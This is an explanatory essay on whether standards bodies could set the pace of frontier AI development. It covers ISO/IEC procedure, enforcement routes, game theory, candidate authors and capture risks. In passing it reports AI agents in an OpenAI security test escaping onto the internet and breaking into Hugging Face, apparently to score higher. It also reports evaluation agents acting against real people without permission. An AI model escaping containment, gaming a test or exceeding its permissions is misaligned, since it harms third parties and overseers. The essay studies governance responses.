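# Standards bodies and the speed of AI development and release

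## What standards are, and which parts of AI development they could slow

A standard is a published document that sets agreed requirements, test methods or procedures, so that different people can make, measure or manage the same thing in the same way. Nobody has to follow one unless a law, a contract or a gatekeeper requires it. A standards body writes these documents through a set procedure. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the engineers' association IEEE and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. ISO and IEC have worked together on standards for artificial intelligence since 2017, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023). In 2026 the AI industry raised the less familiar possibility that standards might govern how fast companies develop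 and release AI systems.

Three events led to this. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents in one of its security tests had escaped onto the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described this as an effort to score higher on the test. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees signed it on the first day. On 12 September Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators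 with employee-like access to each company; common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries; and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI capability, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The "frontier" is the set of models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives the body's planned name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

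### How a standard is made

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI, not companies. Those that have agreed to work on a given committee are its participating members, or P-members. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), the two organizations' shared rulebook, sets out the steps between an idea and a published standard.

Someone first submits a new work item proposal, and the members vote on it for 12 weeks, or eight if the committee's chair shortens the ballot. It passes if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it and enough of them (four on a small committee, five on a larger one) nominate experts to do the work. The committee may ask permission to go ahead with fewer nominating members if only a very few countries have the expertise, an exception that could matter for frontier AI.

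A working group then writes a draft. ISO says the group's members serve as independent experts, not national delegates. Many of the people with the right expertise work in the industry concerned. When the group is satisfied, its text becomes a committee draft, which goes to the committee's members for eight to 16 weeks of comment. The draft is revised and sent back to them until the chair judges that there is consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous, and sustained opposition does not amount to a veto. The committee's leaders have to hear the objector and try in good faith to settle the point, but may then carry on. A developer that disliked a limit on its own speed could therefore probably delay the text for a long while at this stage, but the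 formal rules would not let it block the text.

All the national bodies then vote on the enquiry draft over 12 weeks. To pass, it needs two-thirds of the P-members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast against. If the committee makes technical changes after that, the final draft normally goes to another six-week vote with the same thresholds, and ISO or IEC publishes the standard within another six weeks.

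The default voting and comment periods total 38 weeks, not counting time for writing. A project lapses if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although the committee can get one extension of up to a year. AI companies can release new models faster than this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two more models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of the company. That gap of about seven weeks is shorter than the enquiry vote alone.

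Committees can issue some documents faster than a full standard. One is the Publicly Available Specification, which a committee can approve by a simple majority in an eight-week ballot when the market urgently needs it. The committee may adopt a text that an outside organisation has already published, so a text drafted by the AI companies could enter the international system this way. The specification lasts at most six years, after which the committee must convert it into another type of document or let it lapse. A full standard has a "stability date", no more than five years away for a first edition, by which the committee must confirm, revise or withdraw it. Members can propose a revision sooner, but a revision counts as a new project.

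The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* explains that other bodies follow much the same sequence, with differences in detail. The governance researchers O’Keefe, Leung and Anderljung point out that standards bodies can usually update a document faster than a government can update a regulation, even though this process looks slow.

### What standards usually regulate

Many standards exist to make products compatible. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that governments had little reason to get involved when Blu-ray and HD DVD competed to replace the DVD. Measurement standards fix terms and test methods, so that two laboratories reporting the same number mean the same thing by it. Management standards describe how an organisation should run a process, including who is responsible for a risk, what records staff keep and when somebody reviews them. The AI Risk Management Framework of the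 US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a voluntary document of this sort, and it lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI without naming any specific evaluation. Safety performance standards set a result that the product has to achieve, sometimes in great detail. The American standard for children's booster seats, which is also binding law, runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies the water temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes.

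Few standards of any kind mention time, beyond the length of a test or the interval between inspections. O'Keefe and his co-authors quote a 1998 circular that gives the US government's official account of what a standard can contain: definitions, classifications, procedures, dimensions, materials, performance, test methods and sampling. The list does not include how fast a maker may improve its product or when the maker may start selling it.

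Still, the definition doesn't rule out a pacing standard, since the "procedures" it covers could include a wait. But such a standard would be unusual because it would have to combine an agreed measurement of capability, a performance level for the safeguards, a management process for deciding when a model has met that level, and a waiting period.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

The most direct route is law. A legislature or agency can "incorporate by reference", which means citing a standard in the legal text and making it compulsory. The US workplace safety regulator often does this with standards from the American National Standards Institute. The law can also accept meeting the standard as sufficient for compliance while allowing other ways to comply.

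Elsewhere, the pressure to follow a standard comes from those who can refuse to do business with a company. A customer can write a standard into a contract, and a government can make it a condition of procurement. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores it, or charge more. Courts may also consider a standard when deciding what a reasonable company would have done, so complying can give some protection against liability. O'Keefe and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has repeatedly implied that following independent standards may help show that a company has obeyed the laws the agency enforces.

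Gatekeepers control something that a company cannot do without, and two AI industry leaders have each proposed creating one. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight that would begin with voluntary reviews before release and could later make them a condition of market access, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

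The European Union's product rules link standards to law. The European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI to write a standard in support of a particular law. The result becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that meets the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its product satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not. Harmonised standards are called voluntary because a company may prove compliance in another way, but companies mostly follow them because the alternative takes more work and carries more risk.

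The EU's AI Act uses the same presumption. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that meeting a standard would not necessarily clear a company whose system later turned out to discriminate. A more basic limit for pacing is that the presumption covers only what the law requires. The Act imposes duties such as risk management, testing and documentation, but it does not limit how quickly a developer may raise a model's capability. A pause written into a European standard would therefore not correspond directly to any legal requirement.

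All these routes depend on someone being able to tell whether a company complies. This work is called conformity assessment, and it covers testing, inspection, audit and certification. The company itself, a customer or an independent body can do it.

The word "standard" can also refer more loosely to a company's internal rules. In September the White House and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) reached a voluntary accord on AI safety, and in December the companies committed to having "minimum internal standards" for their own controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Such rules may be strict, but they do not give a company's rivals a shared text to adopt or outsiders a say in the wording.

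### Five points at which speed could be regulated

A standard could impose a hold at any stage of a frontier model's development. Companies have already held models back at each stage, mostly by their own decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes three such holds at Anthropic, all made public by the end of November 2026. "Pretraining" in the table is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

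| Point of control | What a hold there would stop | What happened there in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | The first training run of a new model | Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January (The Straits Times) |
| Continued training | Further training of a model that already exists | Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause training (Axios) |
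| Internal deployment | The developer's own use of the model, including for AI research | Anthropic put off full internal deployment of a frontier model (The Straits Times) |
| Limited release | Access for selected outside users | OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after US officials objected to a full rollout (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) |
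| General release | Access for anyone who pays | Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (The Straits Times) |

Apart from the restrictions on GPT-5.6, these are the companies' own accounts. Tech Trenches criticizes the first account because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The newsletter concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk.

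Standards are easiest to enforce at general release, because everyone can see a release. But a standard that applied only then would not have covered all the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan reports that two OpenAI models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and a more capable research system, which OpenAI described as an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended for the public. If a standard had forbidden OpenAI to release any model before it passed a safety test, OpenAI could have complied without testing the prototype, which would still have broken into another company's servers.

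The gap is wider for AI research. A developer can use one model to write the code and run the experiments for a more capable one, then use that model to build an even more capable one, while its customers still have the first. This is called recursive self-improvement, and it doesn't require a release. It has partly begun. Anthropic said in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. A rule on release would delay the public's access to the results without slowing the process, and it might widen the gap between what a company has and what outsiders know about. For this reason, Anthropic's new waiting period, 14 days before it uses a frontier model to improve future ones, applies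 at internal deployment.

### The competitive problem

"Pacing the Frontier" says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (full text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A small game illustrates this pressure. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a company, counting both its profits and the danger of a disaster. A's number comes first.

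| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies prefer the top left corner, where both slow and get 4 each, to the bottom right, where both race and get 2 each. But A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B slows, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and end up with 2 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios characterised the AI companies' position.

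This may not be the right game. Suppose that racing alone is worth 3 instead of 5, because a company gains less from being far ahead if it cannot control its system. Now A does best by slowing if B slows, and by racing if B races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the obstacle to slowing is doubt about whether the other side will slow too. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will slow. Slowing is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. So A should slow only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. This threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. If one racer is enough to spoil the arrangement, and A is 90 per cent sure of each of four rivals independently, its confidence that all four will slow is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, which is just below two-thirds, so A should race.

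Some companies talk as if they were in an assurance game. A writer in Lawfare, a US legal publication, quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. Tech Trenches says Anthropic's first pledge of this type "never has to be kept", because some rival will always decline. Such statements are weak evidence, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to sound like one in an assurance game. Anthropic's delay of its next training run is slightly better evidence, if the dates are right, because the company acted without waiting for anyone. It suggests that a short hold does a company less harm than the 0 in the table implies. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day the delay became news, although a stock index was adding the company that same day and funds had to buy.

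If the companies are in an assurance game, a standard could help a lot. It would give them a common definition, so that "we have slowed down" means the same thing at every company. At present Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from its 14-day wait. A standard would also provide a focal point, an option that each company chooses because it expects the others to choose it. Many different lengths of hold might be tolerable, but the companies need to choose the same one. A standard could also specify tests and records that let an assessor confirm compliance, which is the most direct way to raise *p*.

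In a prisoner's dilemma none of that is enough, because A would race even if it were certain that B had slowed. Someone has to penalize racing. In the first table, if the expected penalty for racing (the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection) is above 1, slowing becomes the best response to a rival that slows, and the dilemma turns into an assurance game. If it is above 2, slowing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A standard can describe a penalty, but a regulator, customer, insurer or gatekeeper has to impose it on a company that never agreed to it. Some competitors will be beyond the reach of any American body, and US companies and policymakers worry in particular about Chinese developers that publish their models for anyone to use. Joint restraint also carries a legal risk. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that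 fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from safety cooperation even when it would plainly do good. Amodei (2026) seems to have concluded that voluntary steps will not be enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

Another objection comes from Peter Cihon, who wrote an early report on AI standards. He commented on the essay by O'Keefe and colleagues that standards have difficulty influencing the leading firms. Normally those firms work out a good practice and a standard then spreads it to everyone else. A pacing standard would have to restrain the leaders themselves, when they are the only ones who know much about the systems in question. Cihon did not think this was impossible, but he thought it would differ from how standards usually work.

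A hold also does no good unless somebody uses the time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose comments on the employees' letter thezvi also reprints, doubted that the "security measures" and "oversight" it mentions would be much use against machines that improve themselves. Amodei thinks the time is valuable now, though he says it had little value in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He believes that if researchers spent even an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

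## Choosing who writes the standard

Whoever writes a pacing standard has to understand frontier models, finish before the text is out of date, and have enough standing that companies will follow a rule that costs them money. The candidates in late 2026 are the formal standards bodies, the government institutes that test AI models, the Frontier Model Forum (an association of large AI developers), and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that three of those developers are planning. None of them does well on all three requirements.

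| Author | Speed | Expertise | Breadth of membership | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal bodies | 18 to 36 months for an ISO standard | Strong on procedure and management; some frontier developers stay away | Widest: 45 countries take part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Governments recognise them, and laws can cite their texts |
| Government institutes | About five months for one recent US document | They test models before release | Government staff, with comments from outside | The UK institute cannot compel companies; the US practices are voluntary |
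| Frontier Model Forum | Faster than formal bodies | Its members build the models | Large developers | Only what members agree to |
| Planned industry authority | Untested | Would draw on three leading developers | Three founders so far | The founders have not announced any enforcement powers |

### What insiders think of the formal bodies

ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42, and CEN and CENELEC do so through their own, JTC 21. IEEE runs its own projects. It is hard for outsiders to learn how this work gets done, because the bodies publish little about who proposes or drafts a standard, and nobody keeps a public record of who adopts one. Roberts and Ziosi, two Oxford researchers, therefore interviewed 50 experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* They chose a mix of people who write standards, work for competing organisations such as business consortia,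 or use standards in companies or governments. They particularly wanted users because people who write standards have an interest in having more standards.

Their test case was fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and they do not claim that it represents all of AI. Fairness is harder to standardise than pacing in one respect, because countries disagree about what it means. Under the "four-fifths rule" used in America, a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is less than 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said that it would be illegal to deploy a standard following that rule in Britain. A 14-day wait means the same thing in every country, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk justifies it, and many interviewees doubted that technical committees are the right place to settle questions of value. The interviewees'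 comments on speed and attendance should apply to pacing more easily, since they concern how the bodies work on any subject.

The interviewees credited the formal bodies with a good reputation among governments, careful procedures and international reach. SC 42 has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had joined. But the countries that attend don't have equal influence. Delegations from richer countries are larger and speak more, while members from the Global South often abstain. One participant thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Each country has one vote, so a multinational can also increase its influence by placing its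 experts on several national committees at once.

OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from standards work. Interviewees said these companies have no tradition of it and little reason to start. Internet companies needed shared standards because their networks would not connect without them, but a language model works without an international standard on its risks. This is a serious problem for pacing AI development, because a committee could write a rule on when to stop training a frontier model without hearing from the people who train one, and those people would have little reason to adopt it.

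Few companies adopt international AI standards, according to the interviewees. One exception is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, which Anthropic and others have begun to use. Industry groups and government institutes publish so many overlapping documents that potential users feel overwhelmed. Certification might encourage adoption, but a language model changes so often that its certificate could soon lose its value. Some interviewees preferred to certify the organisation rather than the model. For a pacing standard, that would mean certifying the procedure a company uses to decide whether to hold a model, and checking that staff follow it.

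Roberts and Ziosi consider three ways forward. New organisations could displace the formal bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did when ISO tried to write standards for the internet. They reject this because companies had their own reasons to want compatible networks but have much weaker reasons to want strict safety rules. They therefore think governments' recognition of the formal bodies is worth keeping. The formal bodies could also make more use of quick procedures such as the Publicly Available Specification, but these are still slow compared with AI development, and they allow less scrutiny, which makes it easier for a company to get its own text approved. Wider participation doesn't help with speed either, since interviewees described newcomers who reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed.

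They favour a division of labour. Formal bodies would write general standards on well-established matters, which they call "trailing-edge" issues, and leave the frontier to "regulatory intermediaries". These are organisations that fill in the technical detail companies need to follow a general rule. Business consortia and government AI institutes are the obvious candidates. Some consortia already have formal links to the ISO/IEC committee, but the institutes' links looked weak.

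An ISO standard on pacing might require a developer to name its triggers in advance, give a particular person the power to stop training, keep records and define a release condition. The intermediary would specify which test to run, what score starts a hold and how long the hold lasts, and would revise those numbers every few months. This division is sensible, but it leaves nearly all the controversial decisions to the intermediary. A company could fully meet the ISO standard with a trigger so high that no model ever reaches it, so the choice of intermediary matters more than the choice of formal body.

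### How far AI moves during one project

Roberts and Ziosi report that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. One way to judge that delay is to compare it with the growth of time horizons, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises a finding that horizons in a narrow set of cybersecurity tasks have been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has become faster. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the horizon for AI systems more generally was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/4) during a project lasting *m* months.

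| Length of project | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4.5 | about 23 times |
| 24 months | 6 | 64 times |
| 36 months | 9 | 512 times |

If the best model can manage a 16-hour task when the working group first meets, then on this arithmetic models could handle tasks of about 360 hours (nine 40-hour weeks) by the end of an 18-month project. By the end of a 36-month project, they could handle tasks of about 8,200 hours, or four years of full-time work.

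These numbers are extrapolations, and the larger ones deserve little weight. METR, whose measurements are the best known, said in May that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so even the starting point is near the limit of what anyone can test. Growth may also slow. If horizons doubled every eight months, the range would be about 5 to 23 times. A model with twice the horizon also isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

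Even at the slower rate, a number in a committee's draft could be out of date before the standard is published. If a draft set a trigger at four times the present horizon, models doubling their horizon every four months would reach it in eight months, less than halfway through the shortest ISO project. At eight months per doubling, they would reach it in 16 months, still before publication. The committee would then have to either publish a trigger that every leading model had already passed or reopen the text. An intermediary that could revise the number in a few weeks would not face that choice.

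### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act depends on standards that the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write by 30 April 2025. Their joint committee missed the deadline. It could adopt some ISO and IEC standards, but Roberts and Ziosi report that in other areas the international standards were inadequate for the Act's requirements.

The Act's duties for the high-risk AI uses listed in its Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Without harmonised standards, companies would have had no agreed way to show that they had met these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, citing the missing standards as one reason. The EU's "AI Omnibus" then moved the deadline to 2 December 2027, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk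 management*.

That is a delay of 16 months, or four doublings at the rate used above. Companies kept deploying AI in the meantime. Some of the organisations that are supposed to check it were not ready either. In October Britain's BSI launched a pilot assessment for high-risk biometric systems that follows the Act's procedure. BSI could only help companies prepare, because it was still waiting for designation as a notified body, the status an assessor needs to issue the formal certificate.

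There was a reasonable case for the postponement, since a small company with no standard to follow might have spent a great deal on lawyers and still failed to comply. But a committee that faced no penalty for being late in effect set the law's timetable, and deployment continued by default while everyone waited. The high-risk duties cover uses of AI and do not limit the training of frontier models, so the case is little evidence of whether a hold would work, but it offers some guidance on how to write a law that relies on a pacing standard.

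The law could reverse the default by imposing a simple interim hold until the standards body publishes something better. Developers who found the hold crude would then have a reason to send their best people to the committee, an incentive that Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees found lacking. But anyone who preferred the hold could drag out the work to keep it in force, so the law would also need a date on which the hold expires or goes back to the legislature.

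### Government institutes as intermediaries

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in November 2023, has come closest to volunteering as the intermediary. Its programme *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, dated 12 October 2026, argues that AI progress has outpaced several of developers' risk management practices and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute proposes to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but says it does not seek to mandate anything.

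The institute has unusual expertise for a public body. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before their release. It has also had an accident during a routine cybersecurity evaluation, in which AI agents under its control took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute published an incident report. That experience probably makes it better suited to write containment rules, though it is also a reason to apply those rules to evaluators.

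The institute's main weakness as an author is access to new models, which it would need to update a trigger every few months. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. It may need the American government's goodwill too. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute wrote in September that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about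 how long any arrangement will last.

The American counterpart has better access but a less settled identity. The Biden administration created it within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* recounts how the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and moved away from the word "safety". By October 2026 officials were referring to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This appears to be the same organisation, since it sits in the same department and does the same testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* also mentions a recent executive order that tells agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

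CAISI's mandate is to help industry, and it has no power to license developers or stop them. When it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it described itself as industry's primary contact in the federal government for testing, joint research and the development of best practice. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model itself can do.

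CAISSI has also shown that a government institute can write quickly. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and by October CAISSI and two security agencies had published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. That interval is a little over one doubling at the four-month rate. The practices cover agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls, and one practice is to confirm containment before the agents resume work. This is in effect a small hold with a release condition, and it applies well before any public release. An assessor could build on it, although it does not address how fast capability should grow in the meantime.

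It is less certain that the same institution will be there to revise the text. Chris Fall became director in April and resigned three months later, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to *Who is Arvind Raman?*, a Financial Express profile of his acting replacement. In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Closeness to the White House could give the centre's advice more weight with companies, but it could also make a technical threshold look like a political decision, which would make foreign governments slower to adopt it.

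NIST's "zero drafts" are preliminary texts that interested organisations help to write and that NIST then submits to the private-sector standards process, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. Roberts and Ziosi would like the formal standards bodies to make more use of them. The consortium that prepares such drafts has had about 280 members. FedScoop found that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so a company outside the consortium would struggle to find out who had argued for what.

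Governments can also pool their institutes' expertise, though this takes longer. An international network of institutes from nine countries and the EU began work in 2024 and completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). An ISO standard takes roughly as long. In the document, the network, now called NAAIMES (2026), excludes "red-team" testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and refers readers elsewhere for much of the detail on testing AI agents, including to guidance from NIST and METR. A pacing standard would need the material that the document leaves to others, because AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

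Australia may supply the authority that these institutes lack. On 10 November its government announced that it would put safety and security standards for frontier AI into law, with a new regulator to enforce them and the country's AI Safety Institute to provide technical advice. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and respond as the standards change. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not published a draft law, a start date or a threshold for which companies the law would cover. None of the announced duties limits speed, but once a law obliges companies to follow updated standards, a hold could be added later without creating a new system.

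### From Hassabis's proposal to an industry authority

The developers know the most about frontier models, and they already publish together through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how companies test whether a model could increase risks to public safety, for instance by helping someone develop biological weapons, carrying out advanced cyberattacks or acting autonomously. A pacing trigger would need measurements of this sort. The Forum presents the document as a snapshot of current practice across the field. It is a good source for a standard's technical annex but a poor one for its main requirement, because a description of current practice can't include a restraint that no company has yet accepted.

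In July 2026, Demis Hassabis went further and proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, he argued that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because the body would need excellent technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. His point about cost is fair, since a body limited to government salaries and computers may not be able to test a frontier model thoroughly enough to say when a hold should end.

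The Straits Times dates OpenAI's confirmation of the joint work to 15 September. Within two weeks, the plan no longer involved the federal government. According to The Information's unnamed sources, cited by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies had wanted federal oversight but decided to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They reportedly hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and were considering several well-known people as its chief executive.

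The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its rules. FINRA, the model for the authority, works under a federal regulator, but the companies have had to leave that part out.

As of December 2026, the authority is best treated as a plan. Some news aggregators describe it as already launched, but the September reporting gives only a tentative name and a target date.

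As reported, the authority's functions would not let it set the pace of AI development. Testing standards could delay a release if a model failed, but none of the reported functions would apply to training or internal deployment. Certifying auditors may matter more, because an auditor qualified to verify a test before release could also verify that a company had stopped a training run, if a later standard required it.

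OpenAI has separately asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves, Stan reports. That subject is closer to pacing than anything in the authority's reported remit. Speaking to the UN Security Council on 23 September, Sam Altman promised a slowdown at OpenAI and asked for frontier AI standards at both the national and the international level. In November OpenAI also signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", whose signatories promise to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, including Anthropic. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

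Within about ten weeks, OpenAI had backed an industry authority, a US-led global effort and an international declaration. Roberts and Ziosi warn that overlapping institutions allow "forum shopping", in which a company picks the rule-maker that suits it best. OpenAI's behaviour could be an early sign of that, or OpenAI could want a standard and be unable to tell which of the bodies that might write it will ever exist. Public evidence doesn't yet settle which explanation is right.

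### The capture objection

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them and turn those rules to their own advantage. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. CNA reports that he objects to who drafts the rules, who has a say in them and whom they serve, not to rules as such. Earlier, in October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture.

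A pacing standard could favour the incumbents in at least two ways. First, compliance could take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If tests, auditors and records cost 20 million dollars a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns 20 billion and 10 per cent for one that earns 200 million. Second, requiring every company to pause for the same length of time preserves the leader's head start. If one company reaches a trigger in January and another in June, and each must wait three months, the first is still five months ahead when both pauses are over. It has also had a say in what the second must prove before it can continue.

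Other critics worry, conversely, that an industry body would be too lenient with its own members. US Senator Bernie Sanders said that the stakes call for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards, and Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI. A body captured in this way would set a trigger that no founder's model ever reaches, or lift a hold whenever a founder is ready to release.

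Supporters of coordination have some good answers. Altman argued in September that people become most frightened when they think some companies might not do the right thing, and that it is good for the industry to come together to make sure it has enough time. Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that Anthropic had supported a California law whose main duties fall only on developers with revenue above 500 million dollars a year. A pacing standard could set a revenue threshold too, or apply only above a level of capability that small companies don't reach. The hold would then fall first on the companies that wrote the standard, which would make it a poor way to exclude rivals. Cohere also signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so it evidently accepts common technical standards when governments and smaller companies are involved as well.

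Formal bodies are also open to capture. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described large companies gaining influence in ISO through paid experts and seats on several national committees. The objection therefore applies to the rules of whichever body writes the standard, and an industry authority could adopt better rules than it is likely to choose on its own.

The first step is to divide the seats among interest groups. The American National Standards Institute's traditional test of balance is that no single interest group holds more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. A board of 15 could meet this test with five seats for developers, five for customers, insurers and public bodies, and five for independent scientists and civil society. Two of the developers' seats could go to companies outside the founding three. No company should be able to gain a second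 seat through a subsidiary, a funded institute or a foreign branch.

The voting rule then determines which kind of capture the board can prevent. Under ISO's thresholds, the five developers could not impose a rule on their smaller rivals without votes from other members. But they hold a third of the votes, and a text fails if more than a quarter of votes are against it, so together they could block any hold they disliked. The three founders, with a fifth of the votes, could not do this by themselves. If the board dropped the limit on votes against and kept the two-thirds majority, the ten other members could adopt a hold even if every developer objected. A body that wants to answer Sanders as well as Gomez needs a rule close to this one.

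Developers should not vote on individual cases, because a company has an interest in prolonging the hold on a rival's model and in ending the hold on its own early. The board could write the standard's general text and leave decisions about particular models to salaried staff who own no shares in any developer, with a right of appeal to a panel whose members meet the same conditions.

Hassabis's point about funding still holds if developers' money does not buy them votes. The authority could charge each developer a levy in proportion to its spending on computing power, and use part of it to pay civil society members for their time, which would narrow the gap between 80 hours a week and five. It should also publish its drafts, votes and reasons, unlike the NIST consortium, which has not done so for its meetings.

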